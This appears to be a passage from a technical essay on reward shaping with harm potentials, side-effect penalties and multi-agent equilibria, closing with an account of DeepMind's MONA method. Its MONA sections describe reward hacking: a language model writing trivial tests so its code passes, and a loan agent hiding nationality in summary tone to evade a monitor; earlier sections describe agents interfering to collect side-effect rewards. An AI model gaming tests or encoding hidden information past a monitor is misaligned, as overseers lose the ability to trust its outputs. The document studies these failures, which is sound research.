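Goodall and Belardinelli did test potential-based shaping for safety, in an appendix to *RECREG*, and one version made learning worse. Their potentials did not come from a harm critic, however. They came from an automaton, a small machine that tracks how far the agent's history has gone towards breaking a rule. In the test, an agent on a 15 × 15 grid that entered a square marked B had to stay there for one more step. (The appendix gives this automaton 22 states in one place and 4 in another.)

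They changed the cost to

cost + γv(q') − v(q)

where q is the state of the automaton and v(q) is a number attached to it. The learner minimises this cost, so the formula has the same form as the harm charge, with v in place of H. The first version, called automated shaping, computed v from the automaton with a lowered discount factor and gave higher values to states closer to a violation. The second, called cycle-based shaping, set v to the number of steps the automaton needed to return to its starting state.

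Neither version measures expected harm. The automaton does not track the agent's position on the grid, so v is the same for two squares whenever the rule is at the same stage, even if only one of them is next to a hazard. A harm critic would be trained to give those squares different values.

In RECREG, the shaped costs trained the backup policy, not the policy that pursued the reward. Automated shaping slightly destabilised learning, and the algorithm converged to a suboptimal result. Cycle-based shaping made learning more stable and reached the optimum. The paper also tests both versions on a setup closer to the plant, a single learner that subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from its reward. Automated shaping drove this learner to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward, while cycle-based shaping improved both safety and reward. The paper reports these results only as learning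 curves for one grid task.

A mismatch in the formulas may have affected the RECREG test. The backup policy does not discount costs before a violation, but the shaping term uses γ. With γ below 1, the shaping terms as written add a net −(1 − γ)v(q) for every step that the agent spends in q. Automated shaping would therefore slightly reduce the backup policy's cost for each step it stayed near a violation. Cycle-based shaping has the same mismatch and still worked, so the mismatch cannot be the whole explanation.

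The test shows that a potential with a sensible direction can hinder a learner when training time is limited. It provides no evidence about errors in a learned estimate of harm, because it did not use one.

### Potentials that change during training

Let Φ_t be the potential in use at step t. For endless tasks with bounded potentials, Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 guarantee of policy invariance covers shaping terms of the form

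γΦ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − Φ_t(s_t)

When the learner leaves a state, this form adds back exactly what it charged on entry, even if the critic has since revised its estimate. The intermediate terms therefore still cancel, and the total over N steps is γ^N Φ_N(s_N) − Φ_0(s_0). The boundary term for a short window thus depends on the critic's estimate when the window ends.

Suppose the critic estimates zero harm in every state until the plant has dumped its waste, then learns the correct values while the plant is in s_1. The plant received no penalty on entering s_1, so it gets no offsetting credit on leaving, and the move to s_2 carries a penalty of 0.9 × 7.29 = 6.56. A three-step learner counts this penalty against dumping, which is again worth −0.90. A one-step learner records a reward of 5 for dumping and a loss for the next step, so it doesn't learn from this episode that dumping was a mistake.

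The program can solve this problem by storing r, c, s and s' for each move and recomputing the whole shaping term with the latest critic whenever it reuses a record. The dumping step then carries its full charge of 5.90. A program that stored only the shaped reward would keep training the learner on the old value of 5. Recomputing with one version of the critic amounts to using a fixed potential for that update. Once the critic stops changing, the 1999 theorem applies.

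*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk et al., 2025) uses the learner's current value estimate as the potential, so the potential and the learner's values depend on each other. Shaping changes the optimal value of a state from V* to V* − Φ. When the estimate V is also the potential, it therefore settles where V = V* − V, at half the true value. The ranking of actions stays the same. Adamczyk and colleagues prove convergence for learners that store values in tables, and report faster training on Atari games.

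If a harm critic trained on the shaped cost, c + γH(s') − H(s), instead of on c, its estimates would settle at half the true harm, and the charge for dumping would fall from 5.90 to 2.95. The plant would still treat its waste, but the margin in favor of treatment would shrink from 3.90 to 0.95. The designer can prevent this by training the critic on the original harm costs and giving the shaped reward only to the learner.

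## Charging an agent for harm to others

So far, the plant's harm to everyone downstream has been a single number, 10. Such a number depends on whose losses count, how heavily they count, and what would have happened without the plant. Two proposals, from 2020 and 2021, make these choices explicit. Both score an agent on the state it leaves behind, and one rewards the agent with exactly the boundary term, γ^N Φ(s_N). The comparisons with the boundary term and the plant figures below are derived from the definitions.

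### Two payments for the state left behind

A designer who asks a robot to carry a box across a room may not think to penalize it for breaking a vase on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, looked for a penalty that does not require a list of such accidents. They reasoned that somebody may later want the agent to do another task in the same room, and a broken vase rules out every task that needs the vase. At each step the agent therefore receives, on top of its task reward,

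auxiliary reward = β × D(s) × U(s)

U(s) is the average value of state s over the possible future tasks. Each task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a particular state, so its value is γ^n if the agent needs n steps to get there from s. D(s) is 1 if the episode ends in s and 1 − γ otherwise, and β sets the weight of future tasks. The 1 − γ comes from treating the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step.

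This reward measures only what the agent itself could do next. A robot that leaves everything on a high shelf loses nothing if it can reach the shelf, although the next person may not be able to. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, used the prospects of others instead. In their main setting, the others act only after the agent has finished, and the agent receives the extra payment only on the step that ends its episode:

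reward on the last step = α_1 r + γα_2 × expected value of V(s')

V is the value function of someone who may act later. The designer supplies a list of such functions with a probability for each, and the expectation is over that list. The weights α_1 and α_2 are called "caring coefficients". On every earlier step, the reward is α_1 r.

If the episode lasts N steps, the last reward is discounted by γ^{N−1}, so this payment adds γ^N α_2 V(s_N) to the total, averaged over the list. That is the boundary term for the potential Φ = α_2 V. With V = −H and both weights at 1, it is the harm charge. If the three-step plant dumps its waste, it loses 7.29 on its last step, which is 5.90 when discounted to the time of the decision, so it treats the waste instead. A learner with a one-step window would miss the payment. Shaping with the same potential, without setting it to zero at the last state, would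 rank plans from s_0 the same way and move the charge forward to the dumping step.

Krakovna and colleagues' version adds up differently. With Φ = βU, the total over N steps is

(1 − γ) Σ γ^t Φ(s_t) + γ^N Φ(s_N), for t = 0 to N − 1

The last term is again the boundary term, and the sum before it is extra. Regrouping gives

Φ(s_0) + γ Σ γ^t [Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)]

Apart from a constant, the agent receives the undiscounted change in potential on each step, the form that Fischer and Taş tried for information. With −H as the potential, this would penalize the three-step plant too heavily for dumping, by 7.09 instead of 5.90. The problem is smaller for the original purpose, since the damage to a broken vase does not increase as the agent walks away.

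### A dish on a conveyor belt

Rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible can make it interfere. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a dish of sushi travels along a belt towards a person who will eat it. Once the person has eaten it, no future task can involve the dish, so the agent gets more reward by taking it off the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. They compare the agent's behaviour with a baseline policy that represents what happens by default, such as the agent doing nothing. The incentive exists if, with no task reward, some other policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline.

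Their smallest example has two states. The baseline policy moves from x_0 to x_1, from which there is no way back. The alternative is to stay in x_0, from which both states remain within reach. Let F_0 and F_1 be the probabilities that the next task is to reach x_0 or x_1. Leaving out β and the payment in the starting state, which is the same either way, the totals are

baseline: γF_1

staying: γ(F_0 + γF_1)

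Staying earns more reward whenever F_0 > (1 − γ)F_1. With γ = 0.9, the incentive to stay disappears only if the next task is at least ten times as likely to be at x_1 as at x_0.

Their remedy runs the baseline policy from the start of the episode for as many steps as the agent has taken, which gives a comparison state b. The agent then receives credit for a future task only if the task would also have been possible from b. When nothing is random, the value of task i becomes

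min[V_i(s), V_i(b)]

The agent no longer gains reward by keeping the sushi from being eaten, because the sushi would have been eaten by default. The paper proves that in a deterministic environment no policy can earn more auxiliary reward than the baseline.

In 2020, the researchers tested these rewards with Q-learning on small grids. In Vase, the shortest path to the goal runs into a vase. In Box, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the quickest way to do so traps the box in a corner. In Soko-coin, the agent collects coins and can save time by pushing boxes where it can't retrieve them. One comparison agent was rewarded for being able to return to its starting state. The table gives the average number of interferences (Sushi) or side effects (the other grids) per episode at the end of training.

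| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Rewarding a return to the start failed in Box and Soko-coin because those tasks require irreversible moves. The agent lost that reward whatever it did, so it had no incentive to limit the damage. Estimation errors made the neural network version less reliable, but it worked on a grid with three boxes, where the exact method ran out of memory. It averaged 1.04 side effects there, compared with 3 for an agent without an auxiliary reward.

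The researchers set β to the highest value they tried that still let the exact agents earn the full task reward (or 90% of it for the network version). This avoids having to decide how bad a side effect is. But a penalty chosen this way will never make an agent give up its task, however much harm the task does.

### Rescue or interference

The harm value H(s) includes all harm that follows from a state, whoever caused it, so the plant gains by digging up inherited waste at a cost of 2. But if the waste belongs to a neighbour, digging it up is interference under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, because the plant departs from the default for a reason other than its own task.

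A designer who wants the plant to answer only for its own harm could replace H(s) with

max[0, H(s) − H(b)]

where b is the state that the baseline policy would have reached by then. Inherited waste is in the ground in both states, so digging it up earns nothing and still costs 2. If the baseline is to treat new waste, the plant still pays the full charge for dumping and gets it back for digging that waste up in time. The −c term needs the same correction. Otherwise a learner whose window includes the leak would still gain by removing the neighbour's waste. The potential now depends on b as well as s, so the learner's state has to include b, or at least the elapsed time if the baseline always unfolds in the same way.

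The baseline's starting point also matters. Some earlier methods restarted the baseline at every step from the agent's previous state. To catch delayed damage, such as a vase falling from a tall building, they simulated what would happen if the agent then did nothing, whereas a harm critic predicts the damage. Krakovna and colleagues show that this approach fails when an agent opens a door to go to a shop and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The method charges the agent for the vase when it opens the door. One step later, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the baseline instead runs from the start of the episode, the door stays shut and the vase stays intact in the baseline, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

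The harm charge also compares each action with what would otherwise follow from the current state, but it credits improvements too. Closing the door would therefore recover the charge for opening it. The same credit rewards a plant for stopping its neighbour. To reward repairs without rewarding interference, the designer needs a baseline that goes back to the start.

That baseline can also cause problems. Suppose an agent is rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and smashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent may collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have smashed by default and some future tasks fit that outcome better. They suggest rewarding the state in which the vase is intact instead of the act of lifting it. A harm value avoids part of this problem because it counts a smashed vase as a loss and gives no credit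 for restoring one.

Chance makes the comparison harder. If a visitor knocks over a vase 10% of the time, the agent should not restrain the visitor in those cases, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. Its behavior should be compared with the same visit without the agent. A simulator can replay a visit with the same random events, but the researchers found it unclear how to do this in the real world. They also leave open which baseline to use. For a plant with waste in its yard, doing nothing could be worse than either dumping the waste or treating it.

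### One key for two agents

Alamdari and colleagues tested their 2021 rewards in Craft World, a grid where two agents each have to make a box. Both need wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory. Each step subtracts 1 from the reward. The second agent enters after the first has left. The first learns by Q-learning, with a weight α_2 on the second agent's value.

With α_2 = 0, the first agent left with the key, so the second could not make its box. With a small positive weight, the first agent returned the key on its way out. With larger weights, it also carried extra wood to the factory and left the key by the door where the second agent would enter. Some of this help reduced the first agent's reward by at least as much as the second agent would have lost by doing the work itself. The sum of the two rewards was highest at an intermediate weight.

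In another version, both agents act at the same time and the second follows a fixed policy. The first agent then receives a weighted share of the second's reward at every step:

reward = α_1 r_1 + α_2 r_2

This plays the part of the −c term, because it counts a loss when the loss happens. With α_1 = 1, the results were:

| Weight on the second agent, α_2 | First agent | Second agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
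| 0 to 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the second agent's by 90, so any weight above 1/90 is enough to make the first agent return it. If the weight is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which lowers the first agent's reward by 8 and raises the second's by 8.

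The plant switches from dumping to treatment when harm to the people downstream is given a weight of 0.34. It switched at the same fraction when its critic underestimated the harm, so an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a plant dumps because its critic underestimates the harm or because its designer gave the people downstream too little weight.

A penalty on the last step misses harm that happens before the episode ends. If the plant dumps its waste, waits for the leak and then closes in s_6, no later harm remains, so the penalty is zero. Dumping is then worth 5, which is more than treatment. Alamdari and colleagues warn more generally that an agent may avoid ending its episode to delay the penalty. They prove that the agent will end the episode if every task reward is negative, γ = 1 and some policy is certain to finish. The plant does not meet these conditions because its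 γ is 0.9.

Subtracting c removes the benefit of waiting because the agent is charged for any harm before the end as it happens, and for the rest at the end. Subtracting c made the plant's total independent of its window for the same reason.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), the peer-reviewed version, moved the main comparison to a shared kitchen. One agent's extra reward depended on the next user's own value function. Another agent's reward, modelled on Krakovna and colleagues' method but without the baseline, assumed that the next user had the same abilities as the agent. In a salad-making task where the two did have the same abilities, both methods stopped the agent from leaving the fridge open and spoiling the remaining food. In two tasks where their abilities differed, using the next user's own value function sometimes prevented harm better.

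### Farmers and fishers

So far the plant's waste has only hurt people. Suppose instead that the leak costs the fishers downstream 10 and fertilises fields, which brings the farmers 12. At the time of the decision these are worth −5.90 and 7.09. Alamdari and colleagues propose several ways to combine such values, and the rules lead to different decisions:

| Rule | Dumping | Treatment | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
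| Add everyone's values | 6.18 | 3 | Dump |
| Count only losses, person by person | −0.90 | 3 | Treat |
| Count only the worst-off person | −0.90 | 3 | Treat |
| The same, if the farmers start at −20 | −7.91 | −17 | Dump |

Adding the values lets the farmers' gain offset the fishers' loss. The second rule replaces each V(s') with min[V(s'), V(s_0)], so that nobody's value can count for more than it did at the start. This prevents the offset only if each value function covers one person. If the designer used one function for the whole valley, the gain would cancel the loss within that function and the plant would dump. The rule also lets an agent harm a person and then do that person just enough good to make up for it.

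The worst-off rule depends only on people's final positions, not on how they got there. In the last row the farmers remain the worst off even after their gain, so the fishers' loss does not count.

Another rule, for uncertainty about whom the agent affects, uses the lowest value function that has nonzero probability. If there were a 1% chance that anyone lived downstream, the expected charge for dumping would be 0.06, but this rule would charge the full 5.90. It may suit rare disasters, but it weights a remote possibility as heavily as a certainty.

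Weights also shift burdens between people. If the farmers' weight is 1, the plant dumps under the first rule unless the fishers' weight is above 1.54. In one of the 2021 examples, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever somebody walks through it. The acting agent goes around if the owner's weight is 1, but if the weight is 10, it gives up 50 to put up a fence, which forces a third agent to take the longer path as well.

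Equal weights are not neutral either, because agents' rewards may be on very different scales. Alamdari and colleagues call this a classic philosophical problem and doubt that a designer can easily find weights to correct it. They also leave open how to obtain realistic value functions for other people.

A designer can avoid comparing the sizes of people's gains by counting what they can still do. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines negative side effects by their effect on other agents' agency. Alamdari and colleagues (2022) include a reward for the probability that the next agent can still start the activity it will attempt. But a designer would still have to decide whether losing a fishing ground matters more than losing a footpath. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) revisits the 2022 results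 as an example of serving a whole group's welfare and acknowledges that it does not settle what pluralistic alignment should mean.

### Several learners at once

The other agents in these tests follow fixed policies. If they learn too, the plant's best choice depends on what they learn. A stochastic game extends an MDP to several players, whose joint actions determine the next state and each player's reward. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy.

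In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged over an infinite horizon. If every other player's policy is fixed, shaping changes the remaining player's return by −Φ(s_0) whatever that player does, so its best response stays the same. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) allowed each player to have a different potential that is zero at terminal states. They also proved a converse, that a bonus that is not potential-based can change the equilibria of some game.

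If their rewards leave out c, two plants on one river could therefore keep an equilibrium in which both dump, even with perfect harm potentials. The refund works the same way as it does for one plant.

Shaping can still have a lasting effect, because a game may have several equilibria and shaping may change which one the learners settle on. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in 2011 with a game for two agents who always receive the same payoff. Agent 1's first action decides whether they go to x_2 or x_3. From x_3 they go to x_6 and receive 9. From x_2 they go to x_4 and receive 10 if they choose the same action, or to x_5 and receive −10 if they choose different ones. The equilibria in which neither agent chooses at random lead to x_4 or x_6.

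Without shaping, pairs of Q-learning agents settled on the payoff of 10 in 72% of 100 runs. A potential that rose along the path to x_4 raised this to 100%. A potential that rose towards x_5 lowered it to zero, and those agents settled on the safe payoff of 9. Bonuses that were not potential-based, including one of 30 for entering x_5, led the agents to the payoff of −10.

The effect of a harm potential without c fades for a single learner that keeps exploring. With several learners, it could permanently determine which equilibrium they reach, for better or worse. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) note in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the earlier equilibrium proofs assume a fixed potential, so a harm critic that is still learning also needs their form of shaping for changing potentials when there are several learners.

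### When a boundary term creates an equilibrium

Grześ used the same game to show that the infinite-horizon result fails when episodes stop early. He ends each episode after two steps and sets the potential to M at x_5 and to zero at every other state. The agents stop as soon as they reach x_5, so the potential they gain there is never subtracted.

To find how large M must be, take γ = 0.9 and pay the rewards on the second step. Each agent's total is then

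x_4: 0.9 × 10 = 9

x_5: 0.9 × (−10) + 0.81M = −9 + 0.81M

x_6: 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

Suppose M = 30, which makes x_5 worth 15.3. If the agents plan to reach x_5 by choosing different actions in x_2, an agent that switches alone takes them to x_4 and gets only 9. Agent 1 could also go to x_3, but would get only 8.1. Neither agent gains by changing, so the worst outcome in the original game is now an equilibrium. This happens once M reaches 18/0.81, or about 22.2. Above that value, the old equilibria at x_4 and x_6 disappear because agent 1 can do better by steering the pair to x_5. A high potential at x_5 did not cause this problem in Devlin and Kudenko's experiment, probably because each episode had three action choices, which gave the agents one more step on which to lose the potential.

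If only agent 1 received the potential, x_5 would not be an equilibrium, because agent 2 would switch to match agent 1's action. Agent 1 would then switch again, and the two would never settle on a fixed pair of actions in x_2. Charging only one learner can therefore make a game unstable even when charging both would have produced a stable result.

Setting the final potential to zero restores the original equilibria, but it would also remove a charge for harm, and sometimes the original equilibria harm people outside the game. Suppose that reaching x_4 leaves waste that does harm h to outsiders. With Φ(x_4) = −h, that outcome is worth 9 − 0.81h to each agent. Once h exceeds 1.11, agent 1 does better by going to x_3, so the equilibrium at x_4 disappears and both agents give up a small gain that came at the outsiders' expense.

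This change is intended because it matches the full game. If the episode continued and each agent's reward subtracted the harm when it occurred, the agents would stop preferring x_4 for the same reason. Grześ's potential of M doesn't represent any later benefit, so the equilibrium it creates is a fault. A harm potential can't be positive, but an error in the critic can also create a faulty equilibrium. If the critic estimated harm of more than 22.2 in x_4 and x_6, where there was none, and estimated none in x_5, the agents could settle on the payoff of −10.

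Designers also have to decide how to assign a charge when harm has several causes. Suppose three plants share a river that can absorb waste from two of them, and a harm of 10 follows only if all three dump. If the designer splits the charge of 5.90 equally, each plant is charged 1.97. Dumping is then worth 3.03 and treatment 3, so all three dumping is an equilibrium. If each plant is charged the full 5.90, dumping with the others is worth −0.90, so any one of them gains by treating its waste. The full charge counts the same harm three times, but it gives each plant the right incentive, since any one of them could have prevented all of it.

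### Penalties among agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent multi-agent tests have penalized harm and rewarded helping, but none appears to use an estimated harm value as the boundary term. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language model agents that do each other favours outside their intended workflow, some of which damage an absent team's work. Penalizing harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among favours set up as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of requests that the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesters' success rate dropped by the same amount. The penalty applied to harm itself, like −c, and it also reduced some harmless cooperation.

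The same paper tested automatic checks that reported errors caused by earlier edits. One version listed every file changed in the last round, and another traced the broken tests to the exact code responsible. The results suggest that such feedback can help agents keep granting favours, but in safer ways. Tracing a leak to a particular batch of waste would give a harm critic similar information.

*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) uses a task much like the one in Craft World, in which an agent has to drop a key so that another can use it. A correction term in the learning rule encouraged agents to drop the key. When the researchers reversed the term, collective success fell, and in one experiment an agent appeared to learn to find the key and keep it.

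*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) goes further and claims that penalties based on each agent's responsibility for harm make undesirable equilibria temporary. The paper compares its penalty to potential-based shaping and reports a better trade-off between harm and welfare in every setting tested. But the comparison conflicts with Lu and colleagues' result that, over an infinite horizon, a true potential-based term cannot turn an equilibrium into a strictly worse choice. If the penalties do remove bad equilibria, they do so by changing what the agents are rewarded for, as subtracting c would.

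## Short-horizon training with an overseer's foresight

The harm charge is meant to work around a learner's short horizon. *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2025, instead keeps the horizon short on purpose, to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want, through several steps that earn it only in combination. If later rewards don't count towards an earlier action, training gives the agent no reason to take the first step.

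### The training rule

A purely short-sighted agent would do badly at long tasks, so an overseer supplies the foresight. The overseer, who may be a person or another program, judges how useful each action will be for the rest of the task. This judgement becomes a reward called approval, and training favours the action with the highest

immediate reward + approval

The sum excludes rewards from later steps. In practice, the researchers split each recorded episode into one-step episodes, add the approval to each reward and run an ordinary learning algorithm on the result.

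Suppose the waste plant has an overseer who expects dumping to cause trouble. Dumping earns 5 and treatment earns 3, so the plant treats its waste if the overseer's approval is more than 2 higher for treatment than for dumping. The overseer doesn't have to know when the waste will leak.

The overseer's approval of an action must not depend on what the action eventually leads to. The overseer may think for weeks, ask the agent to explain itself or commission research, but must not carry out the plan and report the result. In the comments on the team's blog post about *MONA*, one of the researchers said the overseer of a computer-using agent should probably see the state immediately after each action, to avoid simple mistakes.

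Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to influence its current state and reward and all later ones. The paper proves that this training gives it an incentive to influence only its current state, immediate reward and approval. MONA therefore doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step, such as misleading the overseer about an action.

### Three environments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

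In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended mainly on the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning answered a sorting problem with ten copies of one test, which used an already sorted list, and code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs, ordinary reinforcement learning achieved a higher measured reward, but MONA did better on independent tests.

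The second environment used made-up loan applications. The model summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, earning 1 for a correct decision and losing 1 for a wrong one. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The best average score without using nationality was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and MONA roughly reached it. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored almost perfectly and incurred almost no penalties. Its agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same facts more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did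 not.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box earns a reward of 1, so the agent can earn 2 by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. The researchers based approval on the value function of a policy that pushes in only one box. A one-step agent learned the intended behaviour, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed longer horizons to do the task well, but some horizons still produced good behaviour without hacking.

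MONA training also removed the hack from an agent that had already learned it. This suggests MONA changes what the agent gains from hacking, rather than only making the agent less likely to discover the hack.

A longer horizon can reduce the return. The paper gives a small MDP in which a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91, because the better path goes through a temporary loss.

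### A partial replication and an unanswered question

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the grid results using data the DeepMind team had released from neural network agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. MONA hacked the reward in 0.0% of cases and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath recalculated these rates without repeating the full training.

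Heath's new experiments replaced the exact approval with a learned one. One classifier estimated the probability of intended behaviour, another estimated the probability of hacking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once. Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, so the result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

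It is also unclear how much the overseer's foresight contributed in the language-model experiments. In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the agent earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The results were broadly the same, which suggests that the monitor had little influence. In an interview with David Lindner of the MONA team, Filan (2025) raised a related doubt about the programming experiment. He argued that an overseer who checks only correctness should approve of trivial tests as much as thorough ones, because trivial tests are still correct. Lindner replied that the scoring model probably also favoured thorough tests, and that the team had not tried scoring correctness alone.

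### Where approval and a harm potential differ

For a one-step learner, a harm potential can work exactly like approval. With the harm charge, the learner's reward is r − c + H(s) − γH(s'). H(s) is the same for every action available in s, so the learner chooses as if it received r plus an approval of −c − γH(s'). *MONA* uses a similar construction to prove that if approval equals the expected value of the next state under an expert's policy, the trained agent earns at least as much as the expert from every state. A harm potential doesn't guarantee this for the whole return, because it leaves out the expert's later gains.

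Approval does not have to be a difference of potentials, so an overseer can disapprove of dumping itself, even if dumping and treatment lead to the same recorded state. But repeated approvals may not cancel over a longer horizon. The paper's formula for a longer horizon adds approval once, after the last step, like a leaf evaluation. The grid program, as the paper describes it, instead adds approval to the reward before planning several steps ahead. In that program, an overseer who deducted γH(s') on every move would penalize the plant repeatedly for the same harm, as the harm formula does when H(s) is left out.

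Another difference is that an overseer predicts an action's consequences without observing them and can consider benefits as well as harms, whereas a harm critic learns from records of what happened and predicts only harm.

### How an estimate brings long-run incentives back

An approval signal based on outcomes can reward the first step of a scheme that the overseer doesn't understand. Filan points out that MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning if approval is the action-value function for the actual reward.

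The loan environment is a less extreme example. The researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used that copy's loan decision to set the approval. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later decisions, but it soon learned that a negative tone made the frozen model more likely to reject an application. The agent again encoded nationality in the tone, even though training was still limited to one step.

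A harm critic creates the same opening. If some early action tends to precede low harm in the records, the critic lowers its estimate and the shaping term rewards the action, whether or not anyone knows why the harm was low. *MONA* ranks approval methods by how much they depend on outcomes. The range runs from having an overseer predict how they would finish the task themselves to playing out the real episode and using its final reward. A critic trained on the learner's own records belongs near the outcome-dependent end, at least for the part of the reward that concerns harm.

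The policy that the estimate assumes also matters. In Camera Dropbox, approval was based on the same flawed reward that ordinary reinforcement learning exploited. Lindner explained to Filan that this approval didn't encourage the agent to block the camera because the assumed policy would never push in a second box. A harm critic could likewise assume a fixed, trusted policy, but that would not have been enough in the loan test, where the agent could still influence the frozen decision-maker.

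An overseer who only imagines the outcome can still make a similar mistake. Filan relays Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that the overseer may picture a plan's result, wrongly like it and approve the first step. Filan thinks the worst overseer foresees the attractive result but not the bad way of reaching it. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to favour the plan, and one who foresees both will reject it. A harm critic can easily be like the worst overseer, because it predicts the amount of recorded harm but need not represent how that amount came about.

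### Passing back only harm

A defender of the harm potential could reply that it restores fewer long-run incentives because it leaves out future gains. This is true in Camera Dropbox, where the agent benefits from blocking the camera because it can then get the reward for a second box. A harm critic would not credit that later reward to blocking the camera.

Leaving out gains fails for loans if the designer counts wrong decisions as harm. The reward is 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, which is the same as starting with 1 and subtracting a harm of 2 for an error. Without nationality, 30% of decisions are wrong, so the expected harm is 0.6. If the summary secretly includes nationality, the expected harm is 0. Ignoring discounting, a harm potential would therefore give the agent 0.6 more for the dishonest summary than for the honest one. This is the full difference between the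 honest score of 0.4 and a perfect score of 1, so leaving out gains removes none of the incentive to cheat.

Designers can often describe the same result as a gain or as an avoided loss. Counting only harm limits the agent's incentives if the harm is narrower than the task reward and measured separately from it. The table applies this to the first step of each hack. The entries are deductions from the harm formula, not experimental results, and assume the critic predicts the chosen measure correctly.

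| Environment | Harm based on the training signal | Harm measured independently |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Failures on the agent's own tests: easy tests earn credit | Failures on held-out tests: easy tests incur a charge |
| Loans | Decisions that differ from the biased data: hiding nationality earns credit | Decisions that depend on nationality: hiding it incurs a charge |
| Camera Dropbox | Extra boxes seen by the camera: blocking it earns no credit | Extra boxes counted without the camera: blocking it incurs a charge |

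The last entry assumes the critic predicts that the agent will push in a second box after blocking the camera. If the critic instead assumed that the agent would follow the trusted policy, it would predict no second box and apply no penalty.

### Losses without gains

Because its training leaves out future gains, a one-step learner already refuses investments that cost money now and pay off later. Adding a harm potential can also make it give up a profitable activity that causes a small amount of harm.

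Suppose the plant earns 1 on each step it operates and causes harm of 0.2, with no delay. It can also close for good, which earns nothing and causes no harm. With γ = 0.9, operating for ever is worth (1 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.9) = 8, and its harm value is 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. If H assumes that the plant keeps operating, the one-step learner compares

operate: 1 − 0.2 + 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 1

close: 0 + 2 − 0 = 2

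The shaped learner closes the plant, giving up a future worth 8, because the harm potential credits it for avoiding all future harm but doesn't charge it for losing all future income. A one-step learner that received only r − c would compare 0.8 with 0 and keep operating.

If H were instead based on the plant closing at the next decision, it would be 0, and the learner would again compare 0.8 with 0. A critic that tracks the learner's current policy could make the learner switch back and forth between operating and closing. H would rise towards 2 while the plant operates, making closure attractive, then fall towards 0 once the learner chooses closure, making operation attractive again.

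A designer could also add an estimate of later income, but if this estimate came from recorded outcomes, it would reward schemes to increase future income. As a compromise, MONA counts the benefits an overseer can foresee, which may exclude some very good actions. The researchers' example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts at first, but they later considered it brilliant. The researchers think MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

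The two sources could be combined, with a critic estimating harm and an overseer approving of foreseeable benefits. The plant would then keep operating if the overseer's approval for operating exceeded that for closing by more than 1. No published experiment appears to have tested this combination.

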